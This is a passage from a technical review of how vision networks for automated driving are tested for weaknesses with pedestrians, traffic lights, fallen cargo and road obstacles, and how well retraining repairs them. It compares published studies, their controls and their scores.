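The network may miss a pasted pedestrian because of editing artifacts rather than placement. The cut-out can have a thin rim of its old background, the light can come from the wrong side, and the figure casts no shadow on the road. Resizing can also make the sharpness unrealistic. A photograph of a nearby pedestrian shrunk to fit a distance of 50 m is often sharper than a real person would appear at that distance, and a distant pedestrian enlarged for the foreground is blurred.

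The basic control is to cut the object out and paste it back in its original place. If VASS adds an object to a scene it was never in, the tester has to run this control in the photograph the object came from. The cut-out must also go through the same steps as in the real test, including resizing (down and up again) and edge smoothing. Otherwise the resulting image is identical to the original, and the control passes automatically.

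Pasting back at the original place tests the edges and the resizing, but not the light or the missing shadow, because the object's own light suits its own scene. For those, the tester can paste the object at an ordinary place in another street. Suppose the results for one pedestrian are these:

| Image | IoU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.84 | |
| Pasted back at the original place | 0.79 | −0.05 |
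| Pasted on the pavement of another street | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Pasted in the lane of that street | 0.40 | −0.34 |

The move into the lane accounts for most of the loss in this example. A third value of 0.45 would have meant that the network segments pasted people poorly in general and that the lane hardly matters. The 0.34 still combines the effects of position, background and perhaps size. Some of it may also come from the pasting itself, since a missing shadow could be more noticeable on bare asphalt than on a busy pavement.

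VATLD has a similar problem. Its algorithm checks that the detector finds the original light, then tests only altered versions reconstructed by the autoencoder, which blurs fine detail. The detector can therefore miss a light after a tiny change because of the blur alone. Decoding each light from its unchanged code and running the detector on the result would show how often this happens, but Gou and colleagues do not report such a count.

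Artefacts can also make a repair look better than it is. A network trained on thousands of pasted pedestrians can learn to recognise the rim around them. Its score on other pasted pedestrians would then rise steeply, but it would be no better at finding real people in the road.

### Four checks of a repair

A tester who has retrained a network on its failures should test it on the weak group and on real images that weren't used to fix it. The tester should also run a new search for failures in the retrained network and compare it with a second network retrained on the same number of ordinary images. The VASS abstract gives better accuracy and spatial robustness as the goal, but doesn't specify which of these checks the improvement is based on. VATLD's published results can be compared with each check.

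The weak group should be scored separately. If 5% of pedestrians are in the lane, raising their IoU from 0.40 to 0.60 raises the overall average by only 0.01. In VATLD, Gou and colleagues partly address this by reporting results by colour, but they count bright red lights only in the score for all red lights, and they don't score dark, ambiguous lights separately on the real photographs.

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes how training on adversarial inputs can reduce ordinary performance. Gou and colleagues report results on 8,334 real test photographs, which show such a drop for green lights. This test set wasn't quite independent of the repair with the 940 bright lights, though. The testers had discovered the shortage of bright red lights by looking at the test images, so they chose the repair to suit the same images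 they later used to evaluate it. The adversarial repairs don't have this flaw, because the testers found the weakness with dark, ambiguous lights in the training images.

Retraining on failing placements also gives the network more images and more training time, and lets it adapt to pasted or decoded objects. A fair control keeps these factors the same but places the same number of objects at random ordinary positions. Suppose the IoU in the lane rises from 0.40 to 0.62 after retraining on failing placements, and to 0.59 after retraining on ordinary ones. Then only 0.03 of the 0.22 gain is due to the search, and the developer could have had the other 0.19 without VASS.

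VATLD has no such control. It compares adversarial lights chosen by the program alone with a set that also includes the testers' choices. The larger set scores 0.564 on the adversarial test lights, against 0.528 for the smaller one, and Gou and colleagues conclude that human insight adds to robustness. But the larger set contains 37% more adversarial lights, and quantity alone might explain the difference. Adding 1,242 randomly chosen adversarial lights to the smaller set would have shown whether it does.

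The new search is the most demanding check and the most important one for a claim about robustness. VATLD's adversarial test lights all come from attacks on the detector before it was retrained. A retrained detector can handle those and still fail after an equally small change in another direction. The test lights also come from the training photographs. With about two labelled lights per photograph, a random split by light can put one light from a scene in the training set and another in the test set. The rise from 0.368 to 0.564 therefore shows that the detector handles the old attacks better on streets from its training photographs.

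Gou and colleagues already had the right measure in their robustness score, which measures how far the search must go before the detector fails on a light. They do not report this score for the retrained detectors. Repeating the search on 7,286 lights would take 3.7 to 7.4 million runs of the detector, or 10 to 21 hours at 100 images per second. Spatial search should need far fewer runs per object, because a code for a box may need only a few dimensions.

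## Shadows over fallen cargo: a weakness found, repaired and measured again

Another study with a Bosch co-author gives the before-and-after scores for fallen cargo that the VASS abstract lacks. In *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) presented ConceptExtract, a tool for finding visual patterns associated with a network's errors. They used it to link missed obstacles in the Lost and Found dataset to shadows, then retrained two networks and scored them again. A shadow alters an object's appearance and surroundings, but not its position or size.

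The main network, DenseNet-FCN, labels every pixel as fallen cargo, road or background. ConceptExtract cut the images into over 4 million rectangular patches of three sizes. The team kept 2,533 of them, including all of the roughly 1,000 that contained cargo. The program enlarged each patch to the network's input size, ran the network on it and stored the activations of one middle layer. It then placed patches with similar activations near each other on the screen and coloured each pixel by whether the network had labelled it correctly.

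While browsing these patches, a user noticed that the network sometimes missed cargo in the shadow of a tree. To find out whether this was a coincidence, she trained the program to recognize shadows by active learning, in which a person labels a few examples at a time and chooses the next ones after seeing the program's mistakes. In the tool's standard setup, the user labels ten patches with the concept and ten without it, then four more of each in each of three further rounds, for a total of 44. A small network learns from these patches and altered copies of them, then scores every patch from 0 (no shadow) to 1 (certainly a shadow).

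ConceptExtract then takes the 50 patches with the highest scores, finds the full images they came from and tabulates the true classes against the predicted ones. DenseNet-FCN did worse on the images with shadows than on those for other concepts, such as ordinary objects. A second measure, TCAV, estimates how strongly a concept influences the prediction of a class, and shadows influenced the predictions for all three classes. The network therefore reacts to shadows, but they do not necessarily cause its misses.

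Fifty patches are a small sample. Even if they were independent and the network found half of the cargo in them, the 95% margin of error would be 14 percentage points either way. They probably aren't independent, because one tree can shade the same box in several frames of a video. The comparison also covers the whole image, so a box missed in full sun counts as a miss in shadow if a tree darkens another part of the street.

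### How reliable is the label "shadow"?

Lost and Found has labels for objects but none for shadows, so Zhao and colleagues tested their concept learning on objects instead. With DenseNet-FCN features, only about half of the 50 highest-scoring patches for "dogs" were correct, and about 40% of those for children's ride-on cars. With features from VGG-16, a general image classifier, the figures were about 90% and 70%. A user can check the "shadow" patches by eye, but Zhao and colleagues report no error rate for that concept.

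Wrong labels usually make a weakness look smaller than it is. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, worked out how to correct for this. Suppose a network misses 50% of shaded cargo and 30% of other cargo. Half of the patches labelled "shadow" really are shaded, and so are 5% of the patches labelled "no shadow". The measured miss rates are then

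labelled "shadow": 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%

labelled "no shadow": 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 30% = 31%

The true gap of 20 points has shrunk to 9. Let *a* be the share of correct labels among the patches labelled "shadow" (0.5) and *b* the share among the rest (0.95). The true miss rate in shadow is

(40% × b − 31% × (1 − a)) / (a + b − 1) = 50%

This simple correction works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the network's errors, which Gannamaneni and colleagues found isn't always the case. The assumption is especially doubtful in ConceptExtract, because its shadow detector relies on the segmentation network's features. If those features barely encode a faint shadow, the detector may miss the shadow for the same reason the network misses the cargo in it.

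Gannamaneni and colleagues use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label objects by properties that safety experts choose in advance, such as occlusion or clothing colour. A search algorithm then ranks the combinations of properties on which a network performs worst. The labels are least reliable for distant, dark or heavily hidden pedestrians, who are among those safety testers care about most.

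### Artificial shadows and two retrained networks

To test whether shadows mattered, Zhao and colleagues added artificial ones to the training images. Their program draws a random line across the bounding box of the cargo, darkens one side of the line and blurs the transition. They concede that the result isn't realistic. They then fine-tuned DenseNet-FCN on the altered images and repeated the experiment with DeepLabV3+, a stronger network. The table gives the IoU in per cent, with standard deviations for the retrained networks:

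| Network | Road | Fallen cargo | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN before | 75.8 | 50.6 | 95.4 |
| DenseNet-FCN with added shadows | 83.6 ± 0.1 | 53.1 ± 0.5 | 96.8 ± 0.0 |
| DeepLabV3+ before | 82.8 | 57.4 | 96.8 |
| DeepLabV3+ with added shadows | 82.8 ± 0.5 | 58.6 ± 0.3 | 96.8 ± 0.1 |

The IoU for fallen cargo rose by 2.5 points in the first network and 1.2 in the second. Both gains are at least four times the standard deviation between retrained runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues did not report how much the original networks vary between training runs, which would have made chance easier to rule out.

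After the repair, the study reports a single score per class for all test images, shaded or not. If a tenth of the cargo were in shadow and the whole gain came from there, the IoU on shaded cargo would have risen by roughly 25 points. But the network could equally have improved by 2.5 points everywhere. The results therefore show that both networks became better at segmenting fallen cargo, but not that they became more robust to shadows.

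### Why did the road improve more than the cargo?

In DenseNet-FCN, the road gained 7.8 points, about three times as much as the cargo that the repair was meant for. The number of pixels involved makes this more striking. Cargo covers so little of the image that nearly all errors for road and background are confusions between those two classes. Let *E* be the share of the image that the network confuses in this way. For each class, the union in the IoU formula covers a share E / (1 − IoU) of the image. The two unions add up to 1 + E, because every confused pixel belongs to both, so

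E = 1 / (1 / (1 − IoU of road) + 1 / (1 − IoU of background) − 1)

This gives about 4.0% before retraining and 2.8% after. Retraining therefore corrected the network's labels on more than 1% of all pixels, about ten times the area that cargo covers in the cleaned version of the dataset. Most of the improvement was in distinguishing road from background.

One possible reason is that DenseNet-FCN needed more training. After fine-tuning, its road and background scores were about the same as those of DeepLabV3+, whose scores for these classes didn't change. Another is that varying the brightness of training images made the network depend less on exact brightness, whether or not the dark areas looked like shadows. Training on shaded road could also have contributed. It's unclear from the published description whether the darkening stops at the edge of the bounding box, but if it continues across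 the image, the training images also included a lot of dark road.

The result for DeepLabV3+ is better evidence of a specific effect, since only its cargo score rose. But extra training on images with cargo might have been enough to raise that score. Zhao and colleagues could have checked this by fine-tuning each network for just as long on unaltered images, and again on images with the same darkening placed away from the cargo. The study reports neither control, and of the four checks of a repair it includes only the test on real photographs.

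### A repair with a control

A later experiment shows how much a control can change the interpretation. Yan and colleagues used VISLIX, their tool that finds groups of detector errors and describes them in words, to repair a detector that finds people in photos from the PASCAL collection. VISLIX crops each false or missed detection twice, once closely and once with its surroundings, and groups errors whose crops look similar. Three engineers who work on driver assistance chose eight groups on which the detector did poorly, including people in boats, people inside vehicles and infants. VISLIX had not flagged one of the eight, people with horses, but an engineer noticed it as a dense cluster on the screen.

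For each group, the team retrieved similar training images in two ways, by comparing images or by matching them to VISLIX's written description of the group. They repeated the retrieved images until there were as many as in the original training set, then trained the detector for one more epoch (one pass through the set). As a control, they trained it for one more epoch on the original images. Precision and recall here refer to detected people instead of pixels. The last two columns average the published values for the eight groups, and all figures are in per cent.

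| Detector | Mean average precision, all images | Precision, weak groups | Recall, weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75.42 | 48.3 | 71.9 |
| One more epoch, original images | 72.65 | 51.5 | 71.3 |
| One more epoch, retrieved by image | 78.78 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| One more epoch, retrieved by description | 78.45 | 56.7 | 77.6 |

Retrieval by description raised precision in the weak groups by 8.4 points over the original detector. The control raised it by 3.2 points, so more than a third of the gain might have come from longer training alone. Recall rose by about 6 points with both kinds of retrieval but fell slightly in the control, which is good evidence that the choice of images mattered. Retrieval helped some groups less than others, and precision for people with horses rose by less than 2 points with either kind.

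The control also lowered the score on all images by almost 3 points. Longer training can evidently lower scores as well as raise them, so its contribution to the shadow repair cannot be determined afterwards. In the VISLIX experiment, Yan and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs, and they measured the repair on the same validation images the engineers had used to find the weak groups. A fairer control would also have repeated an equally small number of randomly chosen images, because the retrieved sets differ from the original set in variety as well as content.

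VISLIX is also poor at explaining errors caused by size. It attributed missed or false detections of tiny chairs to confusing fabrics and reflective surfaces. Even when the team added the fraction of the image that the detection covered to the prompt, the language model often treated a tiny detection as a large part of the image. A tester looking for distant pedestrians would therefore have to check sizes separately.

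Yan and colleagues leave semantic segmentation to future work, but *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) searches for weak groups in segmentation networks for driving. It points out that these networks' errors are harder for people to interpret than those of an image classifier, which assigns only one meaning to each image.

### When the fault is in the labels

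A weakness that seems to depend on position can have a cause unrelated to how the network handles position. Haedecke, Mock and Akila (2022), in *ScrutinAI*, investigated such a case using a tool that filters a detector's results by properties of the scene and of each pedestrian, such as sun angle, age, clothing and number of visible pixels. They argue that such human-defined properties are more robust than the representations VASS learns. They used computer-generated street scenes, which can supply these properties automatically. Their model was a pedestrian detector (a modified SSD network), not a segmentation network.

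The analysts selected the 40 pedestrians in the highest safety category whom the detector had missed even though nothing blocked them from view. They suspected that horizontal position played a part, and a plot showed that 36 of the 40 were at the edges of the image. When they opened the images, they saw that the frame cut off most of these people, leaving them barely visible. Without the images, the pattern looks like a placement weakness, perhaps one caused by zero padding. The analysts concluded that putting almost invisible pedestrians in the highest category made the evaluation unfair to the detector.

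The count of 36 would not have proved a weakness at the edges anyway, because it leaves out the pedestrians the detector found. If there were 400 pedestrians at the edges and 44 elsewhere, the miss rate would be 9% in both places. More worryingly, the analysts also found that the detector missed some large pedestrians, including one in the middle of the image, although it found people sitting in or hiding behind a tree.

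Haedecke and colleagues reported both findings to the developers and state that the findings led to improvements in the next release, but give no figures. A score alone wouldn't show what had improved. For example, if the developers had moved all 36 pedestrians at the edges to a lower category, the number of misses in the highest category would have fallen from 40 to 4 without any change to the detector.

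Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe another weakness that came from labels, found by a user of Apple's tool *VibE*. She examined a group of 109 photographs in which an object detector drew its boxes badly. Most showed fruit, so she searched the whole dataset for "fruit in market", and the results included 77 of the 109. The detector did not do significantly worse on the other 32 than on the dataset as a whole. The labels were inconsistent because some annotators had drawn a box around each banana and others around the whole pile, and this caused the weakness.

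Zhao and colleagues could have applied the same test to shadows by removing the shaded images from those with missed cargo and checking whether the network still did unusually badly on the rest. With only 32 images left, however, a moderate weakness could easily go unnoticed.

None of VibE's three case studies includes retraining, so they do not measure whether it would repair the weaknesses the tool found. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed seven engineers and found that they seldom tested a suspected cause before changing the model, the data or the metrics, even though collecting and labelling new images takes a long time and may not help.

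## Editing real images: inserted obstacles and altered surroundings

Existing photographs differ in many ways at once, so sorting them into groups rarely shows which difference made a network fail. A tester can instead edit a photograph to add one obstacle or remove one car, leaving the rest almost unchanged. Edited images can also be used for training, and testing the network on real photographs can then show whether the training helped.

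### Finding obstacles by erasing them

In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) repaint the road in a photograph and look for anything that disappears. The method uses a single ordinary camera and needs no list of possible obstacles. It assumes only that an obstacle looks different from the road around it.

A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes marks the area where the car could drive. This area includes road and pavement, because the network may label an unfamiliar road surface as either. It also includes any patch of another class that the road completely surrounds, since such a patch may be part of an obstacle.

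The program then blanks out the drivable part of one 200-pixel-wide square at a time. An inpainting network, which fills gaps in pictures with plausible content, repaints that part to match the surrounding 400 × 400 pixels. The squares overlap by 70%, so their centres are 60 pixels apart and the network repaints each pixel about 11 times. The program averages these versions, giving more weight to those from squares centred closer to the pixel.

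The overlap matters because the inpainting network can rebuild an obstacle if part of it is still visible. With steps of 60 pixels, any obstacle up to 140 pixels wide and high fits completely inside at least one square. A 50 cm wide box photographed with the Lost and Found camera exceeds this limit when closer than about 8 m.

Finally, a discrepancy network compares the original with the repainted image and gives each pixel an obstacle score. Subtracting one image from the other wouldn't be enough, because repainting also changes road markings and asphalt texture.

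To train the discrepancy network, Lis and colleagues cut people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs out of Cityscapes photographs and pasted them onto the road at random. The cut-outs were 10 to 150 pixels in size, to resemble small or distant obstacles. Pasting leaves sharp edges, and a network that learns to detect these edges raises false alarms on rough asphalt, so the team blurred the images and added noise.

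They tested the method on real obstacles in the Fishyscapes selection from Lost and Found and in 160 photographs of their own from seven scenes. The table gives the average precision in per cent for the full method and for versions with one part removed:

| Version | Own photographs, daylight | Lost and Found, validation | Lost and Found, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 |
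| Original image in place of the repainted one | 81.9 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Pixel differences, no discrepancy network | 15.3 | 21.1 | 23.1 |
| No added noise | 77.7 | 86.8 | 85.0 |

Erasing the obstacles, which gave the method its name, adds only two to three points. A network trained on pasted obstacles finds most real ones without it. For comparison, the best method from other teams reached 70.8% on the daylight photographs. Noise raised the score by seven points on the rougher roads in the team's own photographs but made almost no difference on the smooth streets of Lost and Found. Noise and blur lowered the score on the 55 of the team's 160 photographs that show snowfall.

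On the Lost and Found test images, the false positive rate at 95% recall was 99.1%, compared with 1.0% when Lis and colleagues supplied the true road area. The obstacle score is zero outside the area that the segmentation network marks as drivable. If more than 5% of obstacle pixels lie outside that area, the threshold has to fall to zero to catch 95% of them, and almost every road pixel then counts as an obstacle. Lis and colleagues argue that missing these obstacle pixels is harmless because a car would not drive outside the area marked as drivable. That is reasonable as long as the planning software keeps the car inside it.

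### Obstacles that shrink with distance

Pasting objects of any size at any place does not teach a network about perspective. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 10 cm leaf 10 m away and a 40 cm box 40 m away both appear 20 pixels wide, but only the box is dangerous. In *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022) gave a network the information to tell them apart.

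They calculate a perspective map from the flat-road geometry. For each pixel, the map gives how many pixels wide a one-metre-wide object would appear at that point on the road. With the same focal length, this width is 200 pixels at 10 m and 40 at 50 m.

The map determines the size of the training obstacles. The program lays a grid over the road, with points 3.5 m apart along it and 1 m apart across it, shifts each point slightly at random, and places obstacles on some of them. Each obstacle should look 25 to 55 cm in size, which means 50 to 110 pixels at a distance of 10 m and 10 to 22 pixels at 50 m. To avoid traces of resizing, the program picks a Cityscapes cut-out that already has the right number of pixels, so an obstacle the size of a box may be a car that was far from the camera in the original image.

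The network also receives the map as an extra input at several resolutions. It doesn't repaint the road. The team trained each version three times on edited Cityscapes images and tested it on real obstacles in RoadObstacle21 and the cleaned version of Lost and Found. All scores are in per cent, with standard deviations for F1:

| Inserted obstacles | Map as input | F1, RoadObstacle21 | AuPRC, RoadObstacle21 | F1, Lost and Found | AuPRC, Lost and Found |
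|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sized by distance | yes | 67.1 ± 1.7 | 75.2 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 87.4 |
| Sized by distance | no | 52.5 ± 6.7 | 70.6 | 63.5 ± 3.9 | 86.0 |
| Any size | yes | 56.1 ± 1.7 | 77.1 | 52.4 ± 2.6 | 82.1 |
| Any size | no | 43.7 ± 6.6 | 73.3 | 48.5 ± 6.4 | 74.5 |

The gain does appear on real obstacles. Using both forms of perspective information raises the object-level F1 by 23 points on RoadObstacle21 and 20 on Lost and Found, far more than the variation between runs. The erasing method had F1 scores of 36.0% on RoadObstacle21 and 52.3% on Lost and Found, though it used a different network.

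The pixel-level score hardly reflects this. The network trained on obstacles of any size has the highest AuPRC on RoadObstacle21. Lis and colleagues observed that such networks often cover large objects more completely, but miss small ones and produce small false positives.

In a count by distance on RoadObstacle21, the full version raised far fewer false alarms close to the car but found only slightly more obstacles. Its F1 gain therefore came mostly from fewer false alarms and is less relevant to missed cargo than it might appear, although braking needlessly for leaves is also dangerous.

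The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because in the "any size" versions the program spread the obstacles evenly over the image instead of placing them on the road grid. The road grid has many more points in the distance, so the network may have benefited from seeing more obstacles there as well as from seeing them at the right size.

Plain image coordinates, used in place of the map, helped little. When the training obstacles had the right size, coordinates raised F1 from 52.5% to 54.8% on RoadObstacle21 and from 63.5% to 63.8% on Lost and Found. Unlike coordinates, the map describes scale on the road, so it can work with a new camera if someone measures how that camera is mounted.

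That measurement can apparently be rough. RoadObstacle21 comes without camera data, so the team assumed the Cityscapes focal length and a camera height of 1.5 m, and placed the horizon 16 pixels above the end of the visible road, and the map still helped. Braking could cause larger errors by tilting the camera. With a pitch of one degree, the map gives 17 or 63 pixels per metre at 50 m, depending on the direction, instead of the correct 40. Lis and colleagues suggest recalibrating the camera while driving.

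The choice of 25 to 55 cm assumes a likely size for fallen cargo. On the images used to choose the range, inserted obstacles of 10 to 30 cm gave the best F1 for Lost and Found (66.1%), while 50 to 90 cm gave the best for RoadObstacle21 (65.6%). The chosen range was a compromise, scoring 62.5% and 65.1% respectively. Lis and colleagues conclude that a narrow range beats using all sizes, but their scores for all sizes are identical to those in the test-set comparison, so they probably don't come from the same images as the scores for the narrow ranges.

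A network that has learned to associate each distance with a certain obstacle size could also miss a real obstacle of unusual size. The experiments show improved detection of real cargo, but they don't directly measure robustness to changes in position and size, because neither test set shows one obstacle at several sizes in the same place.

### Painting obstacles instead of pasting them

Both methods train on cut-out obstacles with the wrong lighting and no shadows. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) tested whether more realistic obstacles work better. Their program selects a random region of the road, and a diffusion model (which generates images by gradually removing noise) paints an object there from a text description. A second model outlines the object and rejects the image if it can't find one.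 The program then blends the object back into the original photograph.

They retrained three anomaly segmentation methods, once with pasted objects and once with painted objects of the same classes. The table gives the AuPRC on real obstacles in per cent:

| Method | Lost and Found, pasted | Lost and Found, painted | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles, pasted | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles, painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
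| Mask2Anomaly | 64.5 | 73.0 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| RPL | 58.4 | 69.2 | 94.3 | 92.3 |
| RbA | 70.9 | 78.9 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

Training with painted objects instead of crude cut-outs raised scores on Lost and Found by 8 to 11 points, which suggests that networks learn something less useful from the cut-outs. The advantage mostly disappeared on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where scores were already high and the roads look less like Cityscapes. On that benchmark's other track, where unknown objects can appear anywhere in the image, RPL's score fell from 78.3% to 68.0% with painted objects.

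De Jorge and colleagues don't adjust an obstacle's size for its distance from the camera. Their program picks the size of the region to be painted at random within set limits, and the diffusion model tends to fill that region, although it also tends to paint a bird smaller than a bin. Using a perspective map to set the region's size would combine the two improvements.

### Removing cars to test the road

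Removing an object from an image can show how much a network relies on it to recognise everything else. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested this on ADE20k, a varied set of indoor and outdoor photographs. They erased one class at a time, filled the hole with an inpainting network, and compared how well a segmentation network (UPerNet) labelled the remaining classes before and after. They left out objects that covered 30% or more of the image because such large holes are hard to fill convincingly.

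Let *c* be the class they measure and *k* the class they remove. The measure is

AR(c, k) = images in which the IoU of c changes by at least α / images that contain both c and k

where α is a fixed threshold. If 200 photographs contain both a road and a car, and removing the car changes the road's IoU by at least α in 42 of them, the AR is 21%. The measure counts improvements as well as losses, so it describes how sensitive the network is rather than how much harm the removal does.

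Removing cars affected the segmentation of the road in 21% of cases and of the pavement in 22%. The network had evidently learned to use cars to tell road from pavement. In one example, it labelled part of an empty road as pavement once the car was gone. Some dependence on other objects is reasonable. Removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases, often because the network then labelled the pot a bin, and an empty pot does look like one.

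The inpainting could have caused some of these changes. Shetty and colleagues argue against this because poor inpainting should disturb all classes, and they found that only certain pairs of classes affected each other. Their finding rules out a general disturbance, but a badly filled hole at the edge of the road could still affect the segmentation of the road more than that of the sky.

They then trained the network on edited images as well, including roads whose cars had been erased. Removing objects at random lowered the mIoU from 0.377 to 0.320, because it often erased beds, mountains and other large things that the inpainting network replaced badly. The best version mainly removed classes that the network already segmented well, and penalised it for still predicting the missing class where the object had been. This version reached an mIoU of 0.385. Removing cars now affected the segmentation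 of the road in 9% of cases and of the pavement in 14%.

A network could achieve these lower figures just by getting used to inpainted holes. The more convincing test uses unedited photographs, divided by whether they contain a car. The table gives the IoU:

| Photographs | Number | Road before | Road after | Pavement before | Pavement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cars | 258 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
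| Without cars | 149 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| All | 407 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Missing context doesn't explain all of the low scores without cars, since streets without cars may also be narrower, older or unpaved. But the "before" and "after" columns compare two networks on the same photographs, and the retrained network scores 4 and 6 points higher where there are no cars. This is good evidence that the retraining works on real scenes. However, these scores are for road and pavement, so they don't show whether a network needs surrounding cars or pavement to recognise a pedestrian.

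### New surroundings for the same object

More recent studies keep the object and replace everything else. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, outline a car, a lorry or a drone and have a diffusion model repaint the scene around it with fog, snow, glare or autumn leaves. At each step, the program shifts the image to increase an object detector's error. In 6.58% of the generated images, the detector missed the object, confused it with something else or reported objects that weren't there. Low contrast, fog and rain were common in images with missed objects.

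There is no comparable figure for images painted without this guidance, so it's unclear how much the search contributes to the 6.58%. The team also used a language model to explain each failure, but it tended to describe failures that hadn't happened. For car images the detector handled correctly, the language model's captions were right only 17% of the time. The team didn't retrain the detector.

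A segmentation tester could use the same edit. The object's outline is still valid after the repainting, so the tester can count how many of its pixels the network labels correctly. But the new surroundings have no labels, so the tester can't count false alarms there or compute an ordinary IoU. The car also keeps the lighting of its original scene, much as a pasted pedestrian does.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five object detectors on 131,885 edited versions of everyday photographs from the COCO collection. The edits shrank, enlarged, rotated or moved an object within its own scene, or placed it against a new background. Averaged over the detectors, shrinking an object increased misses by 106%, while moving it had a much smaller effect on average precision. New natural backgrounds increased misses by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, and reduced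 false alarms by 33% to 61%.

To measure how well a background suits an object, they use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). Let P(o) be the share of images with the object, P(s) the share showing a type of scene, and P(o, s) the share with both:

NPMI = log(P(o, s) / (P(o) × P(s))) / −log P(o, s)

If an object appears in 10% of images, a scene in 1% and both in 0.5%, they appear together five times as often as they would by chance, and the NPMI is 0.30. An NPMI of 0 means the object and scene are unrelated.

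Surprisingly, the detectors did best at values near zero. On unedited COCO photographs, average precision was 23% to 35% lower for the fifth of objects that suited their scenes least, and 6% to 14% lower for the fifth that suited them best. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns for familiar scenes and fail when an image matches them only partly. But the unedited groups also contain different objects, and a typical kitchen may have more small and half-hidden ones.

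The detectors had stopped proposing boxes for most of the missed objects, so lowering the confidence threshold recovered only part of the loss. A segmentation network must assign a class to every pixel, so it labels a missed pedestrian as road or pavement. A tester can check the probability of "person" at those pixels to see whether the pedestrian could be recovered without retraining. If the probability is 0.45, a decision rule that gives more weight to pedestrians could be enough, but if it is 0.01, the network needs retraining.

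Zlotnikov and colleagues leave segmentation to future work, but Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) do much of that work in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. They tested 13 segmentation models on edited photographs from Pascal and COCO, which aren't driving scenes. Their program shrinks or moves an object, changes the label map to match, and uses a diffusion model to fill the gap. It scores the models only on the object, not on the background.

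Models that accept any class name as text scored highest on the original Pascal photographs, with 90% to 95% mIoU, but they were no more robust than older models when objects shrank or moved. A model that performs better on ordinary images is therefore not necessarily safer for objects in unusual places.

As a control for the changes in appearance, the study includes Pascal photographs passed through the diffusion model without any edits. This lowered the average mIoU from 84.4% to 83.2%, while changing the material of an object lowered it to 60.0%. Most of that drop therefore does not come from the image generator itself, though people might also find some of the altered objects, such as an elephant made of wood, hard to recognize.

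The step that removes badly generated areas may also hide failures. The program runs a separate segmentation model and deletes pixels where that model's loss is more than twice or less than half the class average. If the average is 0.2, the upper limit is 0.4, so the program deletes every pixel where the model gives the correct class a probability below 67%. These include the pixels on which the edit was most effective. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that informative edits also raise the loss, and chose the factor of two to avoid deleting too much.

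### What a network loses without context

A network that ignored an object's surroundings would pass all these tests but would probably be worse at recognising small and hidden objects. Suppose the appearance of an upright smudge a few pixels wide favours "person" by 3 to 1. On a pavement where pedestrians and other such smudges are equally common, the probability of a pedestrian is 75%. In a traffic lane with one pedestrian for every 50 other smudges, it is only 6%. For a pedestrian close to the car, whose appearance might favour "person" by 10,000 to 1, the probability is 99.99% on the pavement and 99.5% in the lane.

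Context therefore matters most when the object itself provides little evidence. If the network ignored context, it would report a pedestrian for every smudge in the lane, and 94% of these reports would be false alarms. Using context would avoid these false alarms, but the network would then miss every real pedestrian among the smudges. A sharper image would solve this problem, but more context would not.

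The perspective map provides context that can help the network without tying it to a typical scene. It gives the expected size of objects at each point on the road, but doesn't make an obstacle any less likely in the lane than at the kerb. The fact that cars usually stand beside a pavement is a less dependable cue, because the next street may have no cars.

Experiments give mixed results on whether reducing this dependence worsens segmentation. In the test with all ADE20k classes, Shetty and colleagues found no overall loss, and only a two-point drop for pavements in photographs with cars. They also trained networks on just three classes: car, road and pavement. With the full training set, adding edited images lowered the mIoU from 0.774 to 0.742. On photographs with at least two of the classes, where context is available, it fell from 0.797 to 0.754, and on photographs with only one class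 it barely rose, from 0.670 to 0.675. Here the edited images appear to have clearly worsened segmentation overall in exchange for almost no benefit.

When the training set included only photographs with at least two of the classes, however, the edited images raised the mIoU from 0.680 to 0.82. That is better than either network trained on the full set, which contained about 50% more photographs. More data of the same kind shouldn't make a network that much worse, so results probably varied a lot between training runs, and the apparent 3-point drop may be partly chance.

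Zlotnikov and colleagues found no such drawback when they retrained one detector, YOLO, with about 11,000 edited images added to the training set. Average precision on ordinary photographs rose by 1.1% to 2.6%, depending on the type of edit, and misses fell by 9% to 21%. The retrained versions also marked 22% to 36% more objects, so misses may have fallen partly because the detectors were more likely to mark an object whether or not one was there. They also did better on the edited test images, which included shrunken objects.

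None of these repairs has a separate score for half-hidden objects, where context should help most. A tester could edit real photographs so that parked cars hide the lower half of pedestrians, then compare the network's results before and after retraining. If the retrained network found more pedestrians in the lane but fewer behind cars, a carmaker would have to decide which of the two is worse to miss.

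## Pixel perturbations that erase pedestrians

A segmentation network can miss a pedestrian even when the figure has not been moved, resized or covered. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) by adding barely visible noise to Cityscapes photographs, computed separately for each one.

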